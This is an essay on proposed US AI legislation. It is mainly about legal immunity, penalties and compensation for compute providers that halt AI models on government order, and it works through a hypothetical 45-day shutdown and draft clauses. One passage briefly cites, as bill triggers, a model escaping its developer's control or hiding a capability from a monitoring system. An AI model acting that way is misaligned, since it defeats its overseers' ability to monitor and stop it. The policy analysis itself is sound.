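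The FRONTIER Act would give immunity to auditors, but not to companies that halt AI computing. The bill would require the largest developers to hire independent verification organizations, licensed auditors that assess whether a developer is controlling catastrophic risks. Section 5(q) would make these auditors "immune from suit and liability" for losses that result when such a risk materializes in a model they assessed. The only exception is for willful misconduct, which the bill defines as the PREP Act does, with the same standard of proof and a similar delay before discovery. Unlike the PREP Act, the bill has no compensation fund.

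A careless auditor who missed a danger would therefore be immune, while a data center that stopped the dangerous model on the government's order would not. The argument for this difference rests on incentives. An auditor can decline the work, and few would accept it if one mistake could lead to claims for a billion dollars in damage. A compute provider bound by an order has no choice, so Congress does not have to persuade it to comply. But the provider has the stronger claim to immunity on grounds of fairness, because it did not choose the risk and earns nothing from taking it.

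The penalties are also a weaker incentive for a provider that must shut down a whole site to be sure of stopping one model. Ten million dollars a day and possible prison time would persuade most companies to obey, but this provider's customers could well lose more than $10 million a day. Its managers would also have to decide how much to shut down before the order's meaning was clear, and the threat of lawsuits would push them to shut down as little as possible.

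Section 5(q)'s immunity covers losses that result when a catastrophic risk materializes, but not losses from a false alarm. An auditor who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. If the auditor is wrong and the Secretary suspends a harmless model, the immunity does not cover the developer's claim for lost revenue. An auditor would therefore be safer from lawsuits after missing a danger than after reporting one that did not exist. The duty to refer would give the auditor a good defense, but the auditor would have to argue it in court.

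### An order under the wrong statute

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, its exclusivity clause could make compliance with other emergency orders riskier. Under the clause, any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier developer's work on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk only under section 8. The clause applies to any action with that "purpose or effect", so it would cover an order addressed to the developer's data center. No other law could authorize such an action unless it expressly referred to section 8. An action that violated the clause would be "unenforceable", and the developer could sue to stop it.

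The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office confirms that the clause would bind every federal actor. Its purpose is sensible because Section 8 requires findings, time limits and eventual court review, and officials could otherwise avoid these safeguards by sending another letter under the export rules.

The difficulty is what happens to a company that obeys the other letter. Suppose the president invokes the Defense Production Act and orders a compute provider to shut down a model that is helping someone build a biological weapon. The provider complies within an hour, and a court later holds that officials should have used section 8. The provider's customers then sue:

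- **Section 707.** The customers would argue that the exclusivity clause removed the president's power to issue this order under the Defense Production Act, so it was never "issued pursuant to" that Act. The provider has a good reply in section 707's protection for invalid orders, but the court would have to decide whether the newer law left room for it.
- **Preemption.** This defense would probably fail, because an unenforceable order does not displace state law.
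- **Contract law.** The official comment on section 264 of the Restatement accepts that a government order need not be valid to excuse a company, but it expects the company to have tried in good faith to avoid the order where appropriate. An hour leaves little time to try.
- **Claims by injured strangers.** If section 707 did not apply, the provider would be about as exposed as Captain Little.

In theory the provider could have refused an order that the clause made unenforceable, but it would have had to know why officials issued it. The clause applies only if they relied at least substantially on an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines narrowly, and officials might not give their reasons in the order. With Anthropic's letter, for example, safeguards that users can get around might point to a catastrophic risk or to an ordinary concern about foreign access. The letter would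 be unenforceable in the first case but valid in the second. Only the developer can sue under the clause, so the provider would have to find another way to get an early ruling.

The two July bills could also conflict if Congress enacted both as written. A model that escapes its developer's control could trigger both, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could then issue an order under the Kill Switch Act that the FRONTIER Act made unenforceable. A single reference to section 8 in the Kill Switch Act would prevent this. Some of the incidents in the Kill Switch Act, such as a model hiding a capability from a monitoring system, do not necessarily threaten a catastrophe, and orders about those would remain enforceable with or without the reference.

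### The December proposals

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026. H.R. 9925 went to two House committees the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Newer proposals have already overtaken the July version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline on November 19 (Office of Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer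 Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Schiff, a California Democrat, announced his bill on December 3, according to Targeted News Service.

Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues focus on those powers and do not discuss penalties for defying an order or protection for obeying one. But the differences they describe between the proposals would affect how much protection a company needs.

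The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A refusal at that stage harms fewer people than a later halt, because no hospital or payment system depends on the model yet. The developer may no longer want to pay for a data center it reserved for the launch, but its contract with the data center's operator can address that risk. An approval system therefore reduces the need for immunity but cannot eliminate it, since a model may turn out to be dangerous after the government has approved it.

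The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after it became law, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Companies could therefore face a halt order long before the government's safety standards were in place. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a halt order stopped an AI agent while it was moving money between accounts, and a payment went missing, the victim could argue that this was an unintended action. The developer would answer that the government had caused the loss. Unless the final text settles who is right, developers would have a reason to wind down their systems gradually when the government wanted them to stop at once.

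None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, though the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden some. A company that halts a model would therefore still have to check each state's requirements.

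## Drafting immunity for compute providers: a worked case

Suppose a compute provider rents 50,000 processors to an AI developer at $3 an hour each, or $3.6 million a day. Officials conclude that the model the developer is training could soon help someone build a biological weapon, and they order both companies to stop the training run within two hours. The same cluster runs a service that alerts a hospital's doctors to urgent test results. The provider cannot separate the two workloads in time, so it shuts down both. The halt lasts 45 days and costs the provider $162 million in rent. The hospital spends $2 million on extra staff while its alerts are down, and a patient suffers a permanent injury because nobody saw her result for a day.

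In this hypothetical case, Congress has passed a law like the FRONTIER Act and wants to protect the companies that obey it. The 45 days and the penalty for defiance come from the July text of that bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. A provider that kept the run going could owe up to $10 million a day, or $450 million over the 45 days. The analysis is the author's own except where it cites a source.

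### Does the provider need immunity?

An advocate of immunity would argue that a halt must be fast, that a provider cannot check the government's evidence in time, that fear of lawsuits causes delay, and that immunity removes that fear. Each premise is partly true.

Speed is essential when a model is already attacking a power grid, but a training run with two months to go can usually wait another day. The FRONTIER Act reflects this difference, because the Commerce Secretary would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless the danger was too close. The AI Kill Switch Act, also in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have officials writing shutdown rules consider gentler measures, such as slowing a model down or moving the services that depend on it to a backup. In the worked case, a few more hours might have been enough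 to move the hospital's alerts to other machines. The need for speed is therefore a much stronger reason to protect a provider that had two hours to act than one that had two weeks.

The premise about evidence is only partly right, because a provider can check the workload but not the danger. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a paper on the role of compute providers in AI regulation, explains that providers can identify a workload's type and the amount of computing it has used from non-confidential information, most of which they already have. The provider could therefore confirm within minutes that the account in the order was running a large training job. It could not tell whether the model would help anyone build a weapon. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, describes how encryption and the provider's own policies limit what it can see of a customer's data. The article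 also raises the possibility that courts will treat a provider as a government agent if it monitors customers without a purpose of its own, which could make the monitoring a search under the Fourth Amendment. A law should expect a provider to check the account and leave officials to assess the danger.

There is little evidence that fear of lawsuits delays compliance. Anthropic withdrew its models in June 2026, apparently with almost no statutory protection. Douglas's suppliers put military orders first without holding out for formal orders, a decade before *Eastern* was decided. Judge Ainsworth nonetheless predicted in that decision that unprotected suppliers would insist on formal orders.

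Penalties would also produce much of the compliance that advocates expect from immunity. Since defiance could cost so much more than the lost rent, fear of lawsuits would lead the provider to defy the order only if it expected to pay more than $288 million in claims for obeying. The fine is a weaker threat to a larger provider, although its managers would still have to consider the risk of prison. At $3 an hour each, about 139,000 processors earn $10 million a day, and above that number the lost rent alone exceeds the fine.

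Contracts deal with most of the risk from customers. A provider can reserve the right to suspend service when the government orders it to, exclude claims for lost profits, and cap its liability at a few months' fees. It can also require the developer to keep paying rent during a halt that the developer's own model caused. But the patient has no contract with the provider. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), Institute for Law & AI staff writing in a personal capacity, argue more generally that companies should have wide latitude to allocate liability by contract, except for harm to third parties, who have no contract in which to bargain.

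Delay and partial compliance are also more realistic worries than outright defiance. A nervous provider is more likely to spend six hours taking legal advice, or to leave part of the cluster running because it fears for the hospital. Six hours of delay would bring a fine of at most $10 million, and perhaps none if the Attorney General thought the caution reasonable. A claim by one badly injured patient could be as large, and a provider that hosts services for 200 hospitals could face many such claims. The patient would have to prove that the provider owed her a duty of care and breached it, which would be difficult when a binding order had left it two hours to act, but that may not reassure managers making the decision at night.

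Immunity would reassure providers only if they understood it before the order arrived. A statute that copied section 707 of the Defense Production Act would leave it unclear whether the immunity bars claims for physical injury. Immunity also would not compensate providers for lost rent, which is by far their largest loss.

The premises therefore support only a limited immunity. Providers have a good claim to protection from lawsuits by injured strangers, and by customers whose contracts do not cover the outage, for harm caused by doing what the order required. Their claim is weaker for harm caused by choices the order left to them.

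### The case against

Weil and colleagues call safe harbors that limit ordinary tort liability "a risky bet" while the size of AI's risks is uncertain and nobody has identified reliable precautions. A safe harbor has to specify the precautions in advance, whereas ordinary liability lets the company, which usually knows its own systems best, choose them and has a court judge the choice later with more facts. A company that can't be sued if it meets the official requirements has little reason to do more.

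They were criticizing proposals to shield AI companies in return for measures such as publishing safety information and accepting outside audits. A provider under a halt order, by contrast, does not decide whether the model should stop, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot improve that decision. But it does decide how to stop it: whether to build clusters in which one customer can be cut off without the others, whether to warn the hospital, and in what order to switch things off. Their warning applies fully to those choices, which is a good reason not to grant immunity for all of them.

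Their comments also suggest a partial reply. They accept that there may be a case for limiting liability where false positives are likely, and they worry most about excessive litigation where injuries are common even if everyone takes proper care, as in medicine. A sudden halt will likewise harm some customers however carefully the provider acts, and many of them will suspect that it could have done better.

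Another objection concerns insurance. Weil and colleagues point out that companies have no reason to insure against harm for which they will never be liable. If providers are immune, hospitals will have to buy their own insurance against halts, and their insurers cannot easily inspect a data center or demand improvements there. The reply is that a hospital, unlike a provider, can keep a backup for the alerts that matter most. That is a fair answer for a large hospital, but a rural clinic may not know which company's machines run its software.

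Critics could add that an immune company will obey any order, as the telephone companies were accused of doing after 2001. This objection is weaker for halt orders because a developer notices at once when its training run stops and has a strong reason to contest the order, whereas telephone customers did not know about the surveillance.

The strongest objection is that if the provider is immune and the government pays nothing, the officials who order a mistaken halt bear none of the resulting losses, which may be severe for the patient. Immunity makes this worse by removing the only defendant with money. A drafter can answer the objection only by providing for compensation.

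### Three model clauses

A drafter in a hurry would probably adapt an existing law. Three short clauses, each modeled on one statute, show how much depends on which:

1. **Section 707.** No person is liable for damages or penalties for any act resulting directly or indirectly from compliance with a halt order, even if a court later declares the order invalid.
2. **Section 202(c).** An act necessary to comply with a halt order does not violate any law on the availability of medical records, and creates no liability under that law, even if a court later sets the order aside.
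3. **The PREP Act.** A compute provider is immune from suit and liability for all claims for loss resulting from carrying out a halt order, except for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct.

To test the second clause, suppose that a state regulator also fines the provider $1 million because the hospital's records were unavailable. Suppose too that the developer pays only for the hours in which it can use the processors, and that the provider's contracts excuse it for outages caused by government orders. The losses would then fall as follows:

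| Loss | Order | Section 707 model | Section 202(c) model | PREP Act model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent, $162 million | Upheld or struck down | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Developer's losses from delay | Upheld | Developer | Developer, under its contract | Developer |
| Developer's losses from delay | Struck down | Developer | Probably developer, under its contract | Probably developer, under its contract |
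| Hospital's costs, $2 million | Upheld | Hospital | Probably hospital, under its contract | Hospital |
| Hospital's costs, $2 million | Struck down | Hospital | Probably hospital, under its contract | Probably hospital, under its contract |
| Patient's injury | Upheld | Disputed | Provider if negligent, otherwise patient | Patient |
| Patient's injury | Struck down | Disputed | Provider if negligent, otherwise patient | Disputed |
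| State fine, $1 million | Upheld | Nobody | Nobody | Probably nobody, because of preemption |
| State fine, $1 million | Struck down | Nobody | Nobody | Provider |

The provider loses the rent under every clause. It could reduce the loss by renting the idle processors to someone else, since the order stops only the workload. A 45-day stoppage is probably too short to support a claim that the government has taken the provider's property.

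The contracts settle most of what the developer and the hospital can recover, whichever clause Congress chooses. The choice matters most to the patient. Under the clause modeled on section 707, she and the provider would reargue whether its words cover physical injuries. Under the second clause, she can sue for negligence, though she may lose. The third clause bars her claim unless the order is struck down, because nobody acted with a wrongful purpose. She could still sue the hospital for having no backup.

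The third clause does not cover halt orders that a court later strikes down. Congress did not need to address invalid declarations in the PREP Act, the clause's model, because no court can review one. Courts can review halt orders, so the patient could argue that an order a judge has struck down was never a halt order at all. The FRONTIER Act offers a possible fix. Its immunity for auditors depends on whether the auditor held a license at the time of the assessment, and immunity under a halt clause could likewise depend on whether the order was in effect when the provider acted.

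That wording would also cover an outcome missing from the table. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, a court might never decide whether the provisional order had been lawful. The provider should not have to prove the validity of an order it had no right to challenge.

### Four changes to the facts

**The provider acts on a phone call.** An official calls at 9 a.m., and the provider shuts the cluster down at 9:20. The patient's result goes unseen at 11, and the written order arrives at 1 p.m. Under the section 707 model, the provider could cite *Eastern*, since the government had the power to follow the call with an order. Under the section 202(c) model, it would probably be unprotected until the order arrived. The PREP Act protects people who act without any order, but a drafter who replaced its "declaration" with "halt order" would remove that protection.

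Congress should be wary of protecting providers whenever they act on a phone call, because a criminal who could imitate an official's voice could get a hospital taken offline. A better rule would let a named official give an oral order, require the provider to confirm it by calling a published number, and protect the provider for up to 24 hours while it waited for the written order. The drawback is that officials could stop a workload for a day without putting their reasons in writing.

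**A provider could realistically halt more than the order requires.** According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend only foreign users' access to its models, but the company cut off everyone to avoid risking noncompliance.

Suppose the provider also shuts down 10,000 processors rented to other companies, in case the developer has copied its model there. The provider loses $720,000 a day in rent. If it leaves the processors running and the model is there, it faces a fine of $10 million a day. A provider that considered only money would shut them down if it put the chance of such a fine above 7.2 percent. If the other companies lose $3 million a day and can recover it from the provider, the shutdown costs the provider $3.72 million a day, and the threshold rises to about 37 percent.

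Liability is useful here because it makes the provider weigh its customers' losses as well as its own. The PREP Act model would remove that incentive almost entirely. The word "necessary" in the section 202(c) model preserves the incentive, but a judge might, in hindsight, hold a provider liable for a sensible precaution taken in the first hour. A better rule would limit immunity by time. It could protect the provider for shutting down neighboring workloads at first, and end that protection once the provider could reasonably have checked them and switched them back on.

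**The provider competes with the developer.** Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and also develop their own AI models. Such a provider gains when a rival's training run stops, and it could use the idle processors for its own training. It may also have given officials the information that led to the order.

None of the model clauses makes immunity depend on motive, and the third could even bar an antitrust claim, because a rival's lost business counts as a loss. The Defense Production Act avoids this problem by excluding the antitrust laws from its immunity, and the U.S. Code defines those laws to include the federal ban on unfair methods of competition. A halt law should copy that provision. It should also withdraw immunity from a provider that knowingly gave officials false information to obtain the order, or that kept the processors for itself after the order ended. A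 provider that reports honestly should keep its immunity, and antitrust law already protects most genuine requests for government action against a competitor, even selfish ones. The drawback is that nearly every halted developer whose provider is also a rival will allege that the provider lied.

**A customer sues abroad.** Suppose the hospital is in Germany and sues the provider's German subsidiary there. Congress cannot require a German court to dismiss the claim. If the hospital's contract specifies American law, the court might apply the immunity to its claim. An injured patient has no contract with the provider, so the court would probably decide her claim under the law of the place where she was hurt.

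Congress could forbid American courts to enforce the German judgment, as it did in 2010 for many foreign libel judgments. That would protect the provider's property in the United States but not its data centers in Frankfurt. The provider might also lose customers. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a technology policy think tank, warned that an earlier proposal on foreign cloud customers could undermine trust in American providers by creating the appearance of government interference. A foreign hospital would have good reason to choose another supplier if it knew the US government could switch off its software and then block its claim. Indemnity works better than immunity here because a US government promise to repay the provider protects it equally wherever the customer sues.

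### A possible clause, and what it would cost

A protection that avoids most of these problems could have five terms:

1. A compute provider is immune from suit and liability for acts done to carry out a halt order in effect at the time, including an oral order that it has confirmed, for up to 24 hours.
2. For a workload that the order does not cover, the immunity ends when the provider can reasonably restore it.
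3. The immunity covers claims for loss and penalties under federal and state law, except antitrust law.
4. A provider loses the immunity if it was grossly negligent, or if it obtained the order with information it knew to be false.
5. The United States pays for physical injuries caused by the halt, repays the provider for foreign judgments, and pays the provider's lost rent if the order was unlawful.

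**Covered acts.** The first two terms protect a provider that needs a few hours to work out which jobs are running on which machines. They are unfair to careful companies, because a provider that never learned to separate its customers would need longer and so would be immune for longer. Congress could reduce this problem by making immunity under a halt law conditional on maintaining an ability like the one the Kill Switch Act would require of the companies it covers, which is to suspend a single account. Smaller providers would find that expensive, and some might leave the market for AI computing.

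**Covered claims.** Barring nearly all claims gives the provider a rule its lawyers can explain in one sentence, but it leaves the hospital to bear its $2 million loss. This is defensible because the hospital can insure against an outage or keep a backup, and because reimbursing every business that a halt disrupted could cost far more than the rent. It is harsh on a small customer that could do neither. The patient could not have protected herself, so the law should bar her claim only if somebody else compensates her.

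**The fault standard.** A law that protected only reasonable conduct would add little against a negligence claim, because a provider that acts reasonably is not negligent. A law that withheld immunity only for willful misconduct would leave a provider with almost no legal reason to warn the hospital. Withholding it for gross negligence is a middle standard that would protect an employee who disconnected the wrong customer under pressure, but not managers who ignored the hospital's calls for a day.

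The drawback is that plaintiffs will allege gross negligence in every case in the hope of reaching a trial. The PREP Act discourages this by delaying discovery, which also keeps the evidence from people with good claims. A better compromise would require the provider to hand over the order and its own log of what it switched off and when at the start of the case, since those documents alone would be enough to decide many claims.

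The fourth term does not require the provider to believe that the order is lawful. A good-faith test suits a company that can refuse a doubtful request, but this provider would face penalties of $10 million a day for refusing. It would be perverse to punish the company for disobeying an order and also expose it to lawsuits for obeying while doubting that the order was lawful. No separate rule is needed for a provider that knows the order is a forgery, because no halt order is in effect in that case. The drawback is that a provider has little reason to tell officials about a legal problem it has noticed. The developer will probably raise the problem, but may take longer to find it.

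**Payment.** Compensating injured people would cost the government little compared with renting the cluster. Paying the patient $10 million for her injury would cost less than three days' rent. Congress could let her sue the United States, as it did for people injured by the swine flu vaccine in 1976, and spare her the deadlines and medical proof that have defeated many claims under the PREP Act. The government would have to accept that some claims would come from people whose injuries had other causes.

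It would be fairer to make the developer repay the government only if it had broken a safety requirement, rather than whenever a court upholds the order. Repayment in every such case would rest on the theory that the developer's model caused the emergency. But under the FRONTIER Act, a court would uphold an order unless it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so an order could be upheld even if the model later proved harmless. The liability that Hashim and colleagues describe in the SAFE AI Act draft would not settle whether the developer should repay, because it covers harm a model does to other people, and this patient was hurt because a different system stopped.

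The rent is the most expensive item. If the government paid it after every halt, this cluster alone would cost $3.6 million a day, and the expense might make officials hesitate to stop a dangerous model. Paying only when the order was unlawful would limit the cost and give officials a reason to check their evidence. It would also give the government a reason to avoid a ruling, since in the worked case it would owe $162 million if a court found the order unlawful. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could avoid one by letting a provisional order lapse. The provider would therefore need the right to ask a court, after the halt ended, whether the order had been lawful.
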